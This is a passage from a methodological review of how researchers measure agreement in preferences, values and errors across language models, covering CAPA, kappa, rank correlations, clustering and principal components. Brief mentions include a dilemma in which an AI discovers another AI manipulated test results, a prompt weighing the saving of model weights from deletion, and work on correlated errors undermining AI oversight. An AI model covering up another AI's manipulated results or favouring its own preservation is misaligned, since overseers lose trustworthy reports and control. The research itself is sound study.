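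Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, found a similar split between rankings and levels when seven models scored transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. Averaging the seven models' scores gave reliable rankings of the transcripts on ten measures, but reliable score levels on only five. Agreement between individual models' rankings varied a lot by measure. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52 overall, but 0.85 for sentiment and 0.23 for the share of the text made up of specific words.

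Strictness has no direct counterpart in forced choices, since raising all of a model's utilities by the same amount changes none of its choices. Differences in strictness are therefore a bigger concern for studies that ask models to rate outcomes one at a time, where a high rank correlation shows that the models order the outcomes similarly, but not that they would give any outcome the same rating.

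### CAPA: correcting for accuracy

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% for two models with 50% accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to measure whether models make similar mistakes. CAPA builds on error consistency, an earlier measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with the rate expected from their accuracies.

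CAPA differs from error consistency in two ways. It counts different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. The observed agreement is

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

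c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options in a question. The second term assumes that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. The final score has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Goel and colleagues work through an example with two questions that have two options each. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct on one question and wrong on the other. Observed agreement is 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is about 0.51 and CAPA is 0.21. Error consistency is 1, because the models' top choices are both right on one question and both wrong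 on the other. Cohen's kappa is 0, because both models always choose the first option.

Their main finding on convergence is that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They grouped 130 models by accuracy on two collections of difficult questions, then compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It also points out that such measures are limited because they treat all wrong answers alike. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, two accurate models may both choose it without having anything more specific in common.

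### A version for preferences

CAPA can't be applied directly to preferences, which have no correct answers. One possible substitute is the consensus option, the one that most models choose. Suppose two models each pick the consensus option 90% of the time. If they are otherwise independent, they both pick it on 81% of questions and both reject it on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If we observe 85% agreement, the corrected score is

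(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

Without the correction, 85% agreement would give a tau of 0.70. The corrected score is much lower because it depends only on how often the models both reject the consensus on the same question. At 85% agreement, they do this on 25 out of 1,000 questions, compared with 10 expected by chance. With two options and hard choices, the corrected score equals Cohen's kappa with the answers labeled "consensus" and "not consensus", so it is just as sensitive to lopsided answers.

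The correction may remove a real shared preference as well as noise. Subtracting the consensus seems right for uncontroversial items, where almost any sensible chooser would give the same answer. But when reasonable choosers differ on an item, the consensus may be what we are trying to detect. For example, if every model came to value some countries' citizens above others, that preference would become the consensus, and the correction would remove it.

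A population of models could converge without raising the corrected score. If every model picks the consensus option 70% of the time, and the models are otherwise independent, two models agree on 58% of questions. If the rate rises to 95%, they agree on 90.5%. The corrected score is zero in both cases. At 100%, it is undefined (0/0).

I therefore think the corrected score is useful for measuring what two models share beyond the preferences common to the whole group. It is a poor test of whether the group is converging, so a study that uses it should also report raw agreement. Using the majority choice of human respondents as the reference would also help, because preferences that models share with one another but not with people would then still count.

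Taking the consensus from the models themselves is also somewhat circular. Jukiewicz makes the same point about grading, where using the most common grade as the reference makes models that resemble the group look more accurate. At a minimum, the consensus should exclude the two models being compared.

A single average also hides differences between questions. Suppose all models agree on 80% of questions and split evenly on the rest. Each model then picks the consensus option about 90% of the time, and two otherwise independent models agree on 90% of questions. But the formula sets expected agreement at 82%, so models with no distinctive similarity score 0.44.

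*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addresses this problem for mistakes. It uses the answers of models outside the pair being compared to estimate how strongly each question draws models toward the same wrong answer. For preferences, if a share s of the other models choose one of the two options, we could expect the pair to agree on that question with probability s² + (1 − s)². In the example, this expected agreement averages 90% across the questions, so the corrected score falls to zero, as it should.

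Expected agreement can also be estimated from features of the items instead of a consensus. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models and human readers each picked a fifth of the sentences in a document. On the median document, two models shared 62.3% of their picks, and two readers shared 29.2%. Sentence position and length alone predicted an overlap of 42.0% for the models and 25.2% for the readers. Kappa's correction gives about 0.35 for the models and 0.05 for the readers. According to the study, this pair of models was more similar than most.

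### Hard choices and choice probabilities

So far, when measuring choice agreement, we have treated each model as having one answer to each question. Suppose one model picks the fall in poverty over policy A 51% of the time, and another picks it 49% of the time. If we record only the majority choice, they count as disagreeing, even though they behave almost identically. Two runs of the same model could easily land on opposite sides of 50%. Recording only the majority choice can also hide a real difference, since models at 99% and 51% count as agreeing.

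CAPA's use of probabilities only partly solves this for preferences. Its observed agreement is 0.50 for the models at 51% and 49%, and 0.51 for the models at 99% and 51%, so it barely distinguishes the two cases. Observed agreement measures how often two random answers would match, which depends on how decisive the models are as well as how similar they are. Two identical models that both choose an option 70% of the time match on only 58% of answers.

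With more than two options, taking probabilities into account can reverse the conclusion. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options in which two sets of answers have the same top choice on every question. Cohen's kappa is 1, but CAPA is −0.13, because options that are a close second in one set are far behind in the other.

A simpler approach for forced choices is to average the absolute difference between the two models' choice probabilities. The difference is 0.02 for the models at 51% and 49%, and 0.48 for the models at 99% and 51%, which matches intuition. But two models with no preferences at all would have a difference of zero and look perfectly similar, so it helps to also report how decisive each model is.

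### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, or cosine of centered utilities | The zero point and the overall strength of preferences | When the spacing between outcomes matters; check it against a rank measure |
| Spearman's rho | The spacing between outcomes | For full rankings, when one large move should cost more than many small ones |
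| Kendall's tau | The spacing between outcomes | For full rankings, when the score should translate into agreement on pairs |
| Choice agreement | Strength of preference and agreement by chance | When both models answered the same questions |
| Rank-biased overlap | Most of what happens far down the list | For long, cut-off or partly overlapping lists |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement that the models' overall answer rates predict | When the answer categories have a fixed meaning |
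| CAPA | Agreement that accuracy predicts | For questions with correct answers |
| Consensus-corrected agreement | Preferences that the whole group shares | For distinctive similarity, alongside raw agreement |
| Average difference in choice probability | Whether the models have clear preferences at all | When many choices are close to even |

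## Studies that compare utilities and rankings across models

Models from different developers usually rank things similarly, but how similarly depends heavily on what researchers ask about. Published results range from a median Spearman correlation of 0.79, for preferences over types of question, to a negative correlation between the values of Claude and Grok. The claim that similarity rises with capability is based mainly on one study, *Utility Engineering*.

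### Similarity and capability

Mazeika and colleagues compared utilities for the same 500 outcomes across 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. They computed the cosine similarity between each pair of models' utilities and arranged the results in a grid ordered by MMLU score. The more capable models had more similar utilities, and the element-wise standard deviation showed the same trend. They concluded that larger models "adopt more similar value systems", and that this holds across different classes of model.

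This supports the claim that similarity rises with capability. It is less informative about how similar the most capable models are, because the team published the cosines as a heat map and the text gives no value for any pair.

The convergence figures also lack several controls. The team used random utilities as a baseline only in its robustness checks, which compare one model's answers across languages and wordings. Random utilities would be a weak baseline anyway. With 500 outcomes, two random lists have a correlation between −0.09 and 0.09 about 95% of the time, and a shared dislike of disasters such as asteroid strikes could easily give two models a higher correlation. The figures include no human comparison, no separate result for contested items, and no correction for the noisier answers of weak models.

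Another problem is that many of the models are closely related. The appendix lists 33 chat models, not 23. Of these, 14 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 9 are versions of Meta's Llama. Other studies find that models from the same developer have more similar preferences, so the grid mixes the effects of capability and shared origins. We can't tell whether this strengthens or weakens the trend without knowing how the related pairs are spread along the MMLU scale. Reporting the trend only for pairs from different developers would fix this, as Goel and colleagues did in their study of mistakes.

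The newer models on the list tend to have higher MMLU scores, so the trend could reflect release date as much as capability. Many current models score close to the maximum on MMLU, so extending the trend to them would require a different capability test.

### Simulated politicians as a reference point

A cosine or correlation is easier to interpret alongside values for pairs whose similarity we already have some intuition about. Mazeika and colleagues provide such pairs by having Llama 3.3 70B simulate politicians, using prompts that begin with a line such as "You are Joe Biden." The highest correlation they found was 0.98, between Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, and the lowest was 0.13, between Sanders and Trump.

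We can't properly compare these numbers with the similarities between models because the appendix doesn't state which outcomes the simulated politicians ranked. Its sample prompt offers a choice between saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion and saving a child from terminal illness, which suggests that they ranked the general set of outcomes. But the team also asked simulated politicians about 150 US policy proposals to map political views. If the correlations cover the general outcomes, 0.13 is remarkably low, since Sanders and Trump would presumably both prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike. If they cover only the policies, it is surprising that the lowest correlation isn't negative.

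The politicians are also Llama's simulations of real people. Llama may exaggerate the differences between them, or its own default preferences may affect every answer and make them seem more alike.

Even characters played by the same model can have negatively correlated preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities for six personas and the ordinary assistant over 6,000 tasks. The lowest correlation was −0.27, between a "slacker" persona and an "evil" one. Correlations between very different preferences can therefore fall below 0.13, and how low they go depends on the items and the characters.

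### Questions and job tasks

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for similarity between models. It covers 20 models from 10 providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose one of two questions and answered it, or chose one of two job tasks and started work on it. The questions came mostly from the website Quora, and the tasks came from GDPval, a collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. Wang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores and computed Spearman correlations for all 190 pairs of models. The last column below gives my estimate of the range that would contain about 95% of correlations between unrelated rankings.

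| Items | Number of items | Median correlation | Range for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question categories | 10 | 0.79 | −0.65 to 0.65 |
| Individual questions | 200 | 0.63 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Job sectors | 9 | 0.53 | −0.70 to 0.70 |
| Individual job tasks | 180 | 0.46 | −0.15 to 0.15 |

These results support the claim that models are similar. But for any one pair of models, a correlation of 0.53 over nine sectors is weak evidence, because unrelated rankings would often correlate that strongly by chance. The correlation of 0.46 over 180 tasks is lower but is much stronger evidence. Several pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly negative on the job tasks or sectors.

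Categories and sectors give higher correlations than individual items because each category score averages 20 questions. Averaging reduces random error, but it also hides real differences in which questions each model prefers within a category. Two models could both like troubleshooting questions in general but disagree about most individual ones.

A few categories can also account for much of the 0.79. Nearly every model's favorite was "leisure", a set of 20 questions that the researchers derived from essays the models had written when free to choose any topic. All 20 models disliked giving recommendations and making ethical judgments. If two models rank leisure first and these two categories last, in either order, and their rankings of the other seven are unrelated, their expected Spearman correlation is 0.65.

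The figures for individual questions have a different limitation, because each question was compared with only nine others, one from each of the other categories. The 200 questions therefore form 20 separate groups, with no comparisons between groups. The fit effectively sets each group's average score to zero, so if a model liked everything in one group more than everything in another, the scores would not show it. The 0.63 mostly measures whether two models order the questions similarly within these groups.

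The lower correlations for job tasks may partly reflect less informative answers. Models that don't reason before answering had an average position bias of 417 Elo points on the job tasks, compared with 230 on the questions. At 417 points, a model choosing between two equally attractive tasks picks the one in its favored position about 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues remove this bias from the scores, but an answer that depends mostly on position still reveals little about preferences.

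Wang and colleagues also noticed that on the job tasks, weaker models tended to correlate more with other weak models, and stronger models with other strong ones. This only partly matches the pattern in *Utility Engineering*, because convergence with capability would explain why strong models resemble each other but not why weak ones do. The researchers suggest that the two groups may have been trained differently, or that some preferences appear only at higher capability.

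### Rankings of values

Studies of abstract values find that models agree strongly on some and disagree sharply on others. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 16 values for more than 20 models, using a method called LitmusValues. They gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated test results, but exposing it would halt promising clinical trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the values behind each action, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. From these wins, they computed an Elo rating for each value.

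Every developer's flagship model ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning consistently ranked near the bottom. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, a student's essay contains a hidden cry for help, and the AI has instructions to grade only the writing. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report the concern, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

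A disagreement like this barely affects a rank correlation. If care moves from 2nd to 11th in a ranking of 16 values, and the values ranked 3rd to 11th each move up one place, the Spearman correlation with the original ranking is still 0.87. A study that reported only the correlation would miss a difference that changes what the models do.

Chiu and colleagues found that models of different sizes within a family usually had consistent rankings, except in Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Ministral. If larger models were converging on a common ranking, we would expect rankings to change more with size, although a comparison within families can't rule out convergence between families.

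The way researchers ask about values can matter more than which model they ask. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important, both ranked privacy 14th, but in the dilemmas both ranked it first. The Spearman correlation between a model's stated ranking and its ranking from the dilemmas was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Two models can therefore agree with each other under both methods even when each model's ranking changes from one method to the other.

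Models seem to agree especially closely on stated values. According to Wang and colleagues, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found nearly perfect consistency between models' stated values, far above a human baseline, but the models' behavior often diverged from those values. If this is right, asking models directly about their values will make them look more similar than studying their choices would.

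At the other extreme, *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, an Alignment Forum post by Tim, reports a negative correlation between the value rankings of Claude and Grok. The rankings cover 3,302 values, such as "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft", and come from responses to 43,960 chat questions. Each question pits two values against each other, and an automated grader scores how strongly the response expresses each one. Tim treated each question as a contest between the two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, with an extra term for questions worded to favor one side.

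Each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, so the rankings are noisy. But random error tends to pull correlations toward zero, so it is unlikely to explain a negative one. The fitted rankings also correctly predicted 85.6% of held-out contests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88.1% for Grok-4, where chance is 50%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, they predicted only 62.4%. A low correlation between o4-mini and another model would be harder to interpret, because it could just mean that the ranking describes o4-mini badly.

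Willingness to answer probably contributes to the difference between Claude and Grok. In one example, a user who claimed to be helping police with a cold case asked how to recover deleted files. Claude declined to give technical details, and the grader scored the response 0 out of 6 for "experience sharing" and 2 for "legal justice". A model that refuses more often tends to score lower on values that a response can express only by helping.

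The questions come from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which compared models by estimating, for each pair, the probability that one expresses a value given that the other does. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed minimal correspondence, while Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet corresponded moderately, as did GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. These probabilities depend on how common each value is. If two models independently express kindness in 80% of responses, the probability that one does so given that the other does is also 80%.

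*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) estimated how strongly each model leans toward one of two opposing opinions and correlated these leanings across models. Most correlations were positive, and they were again usually higher between models from the same family.

Pearson correlation is risky for this kind of data because it depends on which opinion in each pair counts as positive, and that choice is arbitrary. Suppose one model has leans of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 on three pairs, and another has 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. They favor the same opinion in every pair, yet their Pearson correlation is −1. If we relabel the second pair so that both leans become −1.0, the correlation rises to 0.94. The cosine is 0.95 under both labelings. Cosine is the better choice here because zero is meaningful, indicating no lean in either direction.

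### People, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard covers items that reasonable choosers often disagree about. It uses six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, to rank people, and four to rank companies and countries. Each ranking combines answers to several questions. For people, the models choose whom they would rather work for and support, whose growing influence they would welcome, whom they trust to do the right thing, and whom they care about more.

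*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) reports "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed", but it doesn't report a correlation or any other measure of similarity between models. The quoted statement could mean that the models differ from one another, or only that they favor some people over others, so it isn't evidence for or against convergence.

Every model on one of the dashboard's boards answers every pair in both orders, and the site publishes the result for each pair. Anyone could use these results to compute choice agreement directly, without the adaptive-sampling problem that affects *Utility Engineering*. It would be best to compute it separately for each question, because two models might trust the same people but want different people to gain influence.

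*LLMs Contain Multitudes* shows that models can have opposite biases about countries. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favored richer, Western places, and that its answers diverged from GPT-4o's by less than 3%. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* asked five other models to compare 15 countries on six traits. On subjective traits, such as which country has "better vibes", the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models all leaned toward the Global South. Testing only the two OpenAI models might have led researchers to conclude that models share a preference for the Global North.

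### Choices among close substitutes

The clearest evidence of disagreement comes from questions with many similar options. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In the main task, they described a traveler and a departure airport, listed 300 possible destinations, and asked the model for the probability of each. They repeated each prompt up to 20 times and averaged the answers. They also tested the models on restaurants and consumer products.

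To compare two models, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If p and q are the distributions and m is their average, then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

where KL(p, m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all options. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when they have no options in common. Two models that each spread their probability evenly over ten destinations, five of them shared, would have a divergence of 0.5.

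The table shows the results for three sizes of Llama, averaged over 20 types of traveler.

| Models | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Overlap of top five destinations | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 405B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 30% |
| 8B and 70B | 0.47 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 8B and 405B | 0.50 | 0.08 | 20% |

By contrast, two separate answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average top-five overlap of 0.72. Huang and colleagues conclude that models agree little even on their most likely choices. They also found that switching between the 8B model and a larger one changed the distribution more than any change they made to the prompt, including changing the traveler's age.

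The Llama figures may overstate how unusual that family is. For Qwen and Mistral, the divergence between model sizes was 0.14 to 0.28, but the researchers measured it in a single setting instead of averaging over travelers. Llama's range was 0.17 to 0.33 when measured the same way.

Models with little consensus can still agree more often than random choosers would. The two larger Llama models made the same first choice among 300 airports 30% of the time, while two random choosers would do so once in 300 tries. A fairer baseline would account for some airports being much busier than others. These two models were the most similar pair, which fits the idea that similarity rises with capability, but they are also the closest in relative size.

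The prompt asks what a particular traveler would choose, so a model may be predicting human behavior instead of choosing for itself. These distributions are therefore not quite preferences in the sense used elsewhere.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Items | Result | What it suggests about convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 outcomes, from trivial to catastrophic | Cosine rises with MMLU score | Similarity rises with capability |
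| Wang and colleagues | 200 questions and 180 job tasks | Median Spearman of 0.63 and 0.46 | Models are moderately similar |
| Chiu and colleagues | 16 values in dilemmas | Agreement on privacy, disagreement on care | Models are similar on some values |
| *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* | Pairs of opposing opinions | Mostly positive Pearson correlations | Models are similar, especially within families |
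| Tim | 3,302 values in chat questions | Negative correlation between Claude and Grok | Some models have opposed values |
| Huang and colleagues | 300 airports, plus restaurants and products | Top-five overlap of 0.08 to 0.12 between Llama sizes | Models rarely share specific top choices |

Much of the variation probably comes from the items being compared. Models have far fewer easy chances to agree on a list of airports than on the broad set of outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Questions that force a conflict between two values leave out the easy comparisons in which one option is better by every standard.

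Differences in measures also explain some of the apparent contradictions between studies. Suppose two models' scores for 300 airports follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, similar to what Wang and colleagues found for job tasks. On average, the models would share fewer than one of their top five airports. Even with a correlation of 0.9, they would share only about three. The low overlap that Huang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a moderate correlation over the whole list.

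Models that rank outcomes in the same order can also differ on other measurements. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that estimates of risk preference varied by nearly a factor of four across model families. All of these models could still rank sums of money identically, with a Spearman correlation of 1, because cautious and bold choosers both prefer $200 to $100.

Models can disagree even when each one answers consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. A single ranking could therefore predict each model's choices well, but the rankings can still differ between models. The study doesn't report correlations between the models, although its fitted utilities would be enough to compute them.

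No study in the table tests whether models are more similar than a demanding baseline would predict. *Knowing But Not Doing* comes closest because it includes a human baseline, but that baseline is for stated values. Only *Utility Engineering* directly tests whether similarity changes with capability, and it uses the broadest mix of outcomes, on which agreement is easiest. Repeating that test on contested items, with the same models and measure, would show whether the trend depends on items that are easy to agree on.

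## Grouping models by their preferences

Twenty models have 190 pairwise similarities, too many to take in one at a time, so researchers often sort the models into groups or plot them on a map with similar models close together. But the software produces groups and maps even when the models have nothing in common, so its output alone isn't evidence that real groups exist. Studies that group models by values or moral choices often find that models from the same developer resemble each other, although a single update can move a model into a different group.

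### Building a tree

Hierarchical clustering starts by turning each similarity into a distance. For correlations, the usual formula is

d = 1 − r

The distance between two models is 0 if their utilities are perfectly correlated, 1 if they are uncorrelated, and 2 if they are exact opposites. The software starts with each model in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until only one is left. Researchers draw the merges as a tree, or dendrogram, where the height of each join shows how far apart the two groups were. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a set of groups. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) used this method to compare models' judgments of moral topics across countries.

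The researcher also has to decide how to measure the distance between groups of several models. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest pair of models, one from each group. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. Ward's method merges the two groups whose union least increases the total squared distance between each model and its group's average.

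This choice can change the result. Suppose five models have these correlations:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| B | | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| C | | | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| D | | | | 0.84 |

The models form a chain. Each one is close to its neighbors, and there is no obvious gap. The two simplest linkage rules merge them as follows:

| Step | Single linkage | Complete linkage |
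|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joins B at 0.10 | A joins B at 0.10 |
| 2 | C joins AB at 0.12 | C joins D at 0.14 |
| 3 | D joins ABC at 0.14 | E joins CD at 0.30 |
| 4 | E joins ABCD at 0.16 | AB joins CDE at 0.52 |

Cutting either tree into two groups gives a misleading picture of the chain. Single linkage gives ABCD and E, which makes E look like an outlier. Complete linkage gives AB and CDE, and the jump from 0.30 to 0.52 makes these look like two well-separated groups.

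A tree can show convincing groups even when the models are unrelated. If 20 models had random utilities for 500 outcomes, the most similar pair would have a correlation of about 0.12 by chance. With distance measured as one minus the correlation, the tree would start merging at about 0.88 and finish near 1. A plot whose axis covered only that range would show clear branches and sub-branches, so it's worth checking the merge heights before interpreting the groups.

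### Testing the groups

A common check on the number of groups is the silhouette score. For each model, it compares the average distance to the rest of its own group (a) with the average distance to the nearest other group (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means a model is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The average score for the groups AB and CDE is 0.43, which could be mistaken for moderate support for two groups even though the models form a chain. Model C scores −0.23 because it is closer on average to A and B than to D and E.

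The score therefore needs a baseline. A researcher can simulate many sets of models that all belong to one group, with the same average correlation and measurement noise as the real models, and cluster them with the same rule. If the simulated sets often score as high as the real set, the real score is not evidence of more than one group. (One reanalysis, covered in the section on null baselines, rejected a two-cluster picture of models' outputs.) It also helps to try several linkage rules and to group the models separately on each half of the outcomes. Real groups should stay mostly the same in both checks, although a model whose choices mix several orderings may fall between groups.

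In *REGARD*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models questions in Russian about their views on 500 people, places, events and other subjects from post-Soviet countries. Another model scored how positive and emotionally intense each answer was, and how powerful it made the subject seem. They then clustered the models with Ward's method, using each model's three average scores and its share of generic answers. They chose the number of groups by eye, after seeing three clearly separated branches, which they named evasive, moderate and expressive.

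The groups cut across country, model family and size. YandexGPT, a Russian model, was in the evasive group with two Qwen models and a Ministral, while GigaChat, also Russian, was in the expressive group. But the generic-answer rate probably strongly influenced the tree. It ranged from 0.2% to 55%, while average positivity stayed between 0.61 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the researchers didn't rescale the four features, as the small distances in their tree suggest, the generic-answer rate accounts for about 82% of the squared distance between YandexGPT and GLM-4.7, the most intense model.

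Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that this feature partly predetermines the result. When they removed the generic answers, the evasive models still scored 0.14 lower on intensity than the expressive ones, so the difference in tone seems real. But it doesn't show whether the models form three groups or a continuous range, and a difference in tone isn't necessarily a difference in preferences.

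A stronger test compares the tree with groups that the researcher predicted in advance. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) did this in one small model, OLMo-2 1B, by clustering its internal representations of six moral concepts. Based on moral foundations theory, an influential account of human morality, the researchers expected care, fairness and liberty to form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity to form another. The model's tree didn't show this split at any layer.

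A match would have been weak evidence anyway. Six items can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random even split would match the theory 10% of the time. The most consistent pattern was that care and sanctity were in the same group at 10 of 16 layers, which isn't very surprising either. Any given pair would share a group in 40% of random even splits, and this pair was the most frequent of 15.

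### Principal components as a map

Principal component analysis turns long utility vectors into a few coordinates. It starts by subtracting the average utility of each outcome across all the models. If u_m(i) is model m's utility for outcome i, and ū(i) is the average for that outcome, the analysis uses

x_m(i) = u_m(i) − ū(i)

It then looks for a set of weights w(i), with squares that add up to 1, for which the models' scores

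score_m = Σ w(i) x_m(i)

are as spread out as possible. These scores are the first principal component. The second uses weights at a right angle to the first and captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. A map plots the first component against the second. Each component's share of variance is the sum of its squared scores divided by the sum of all the squared x values.

The first step removes the common profile, so the map shows only how models differ from the average model. On a map of the two models in the earlier six-outcome example, poverty and the asteroid would drop out. The models would sit at opposite ends of an axis that explains 100% of the variance, even though their cosine similarity is 0.84. If their differences were a hundred times smaller, the plot would look the same except for the numbers on the axis.

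Plotting models on the first two components produces a map even when the data are random. With 20 unrelated models and 500 outcomes, those components would capture about 14% of the variance. With ten unrelated models, they would capture about 27%, because the variance is divided among fewer components. To find the baseline for a particular dataset, researchers can shuffle each outcome's utilities among the models, which keeps each outcome's average and spread but breaks any pattern across outcomes. They can repeat the analysis on many shuffled datasets and keep only the original components that capture more variance than the shuffled ones.

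In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages per model. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favorable each of its descriptions was. The team averaged the ratings for each of 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union, and used the averages to map every combination of model and language. The first component explained 54.7% of the variance and ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second explained 11.3%.

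If the 61 averages varied independently, the first component would explain about 5% of the variance. A fair baseline would be higher because one person can have several tags, but 54.7% is still very likely to reflect a real pattern. A model's position on the map depended on both the language of the prompt and its developer's region, so a model could have different neighbors in Arabic and in English.

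The map in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) is harder to interpret. It plots models by the words they use in moral reasoning, and its two axes explain 22.3% and 16.6% of the variance. Because the map omits more than 60% of the variation, two models that appear side by side may still use quite different vocabulary. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* concludes that training method shapes the groups more than size does. That conclusion applies to moral language, and two models could use the same language to defend opposite choices.

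### The political map in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues used principal component analysis to compare models' political preferences. They fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals on subjects such as healthcare, education and immigration. They did this for the models and for more than 30 political entities simulated by Llama 3.3 70B, including individual politicians and party averages. They then analyzed all the utility vectors together and plotted a selection of the models and political entities.

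The first component clearly separated left from right. Most models were close together, which the team described as consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning bias and with utility convergence. The text doesn't give the share of variance that either axis explains.

The map is useful for seeing which simulated politicians the models are closest to, but much less useful for judging how similar the models are to one another, because the politicians' range of positions sets the scale. Suppose the models' positions on a left-right axis run from −1 to 1. If we plot the models alone, they fill the width of the page. If we add politicians whose positions run from −10 to 10, the same models take up a tenth of the width and look like a tight cluster, even though their preferences haven't changed.

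Including politicians also affects which differences the map can show. National politicians disagree mainly along party lines, so the axis with the most variance will probably be left versus right. If the models disagree strongly about a proposal that splits both parties equally, such as a rule on daylight saving time, that disagreement might be the main axis of a map of models alone but barely show up on the joint map.

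Inaccurate simulations would distort the scale too. For example, if Llama's simulations doubled the gap between the parties, the models would appear half as far apart relative to the politicians.

To show that the models have similar political preferences, the team could report the correlations between models on the 150 policies, or compare the average distance between two models with the distance between two members of the same party. Calculating these distances from all 150 policies would keep the information that a two-dimensional plot loses. Ordinary voters would be a better reference than politicians, since politicians are probably further apart than the public on most of these issues.

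### Testing for resemblance: the One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census*, by Tapan Parikh, shows how to test whether models resemble each other without relying on a picture. Parikh asked 105 models 96 questions that call for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and collected 78,348 usable answers. The study measures models' answers to trivial questions rather than their values, but researchers could use a similar approach for preferences.

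Most questions have a strongly favored answer. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer took at least 80%. Agreement on "oak" therefore reveals almost nothing about how two models are related, so Parikh looked for pairs that share unusual answers. Testing each of the 5,460 pairs at the usual 5% level would flag about 273 by chance, and Parikh corrected for this in each of three successive tests.

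| What the test controls for | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| How rare each shared answer is | 259 |
| How often each model avoids the most common answer | 515 |
| Both how often it avoids that answer and how far down the list it then goes | 0 |

The first test can make two models look more alike than they are if both tend to avoid the favorite. The second test accounts for this but uses a different baseline, so the count can rise. Pairs from the same family were at the top of the list, including GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol and Llama 3.3 with Llama 4.

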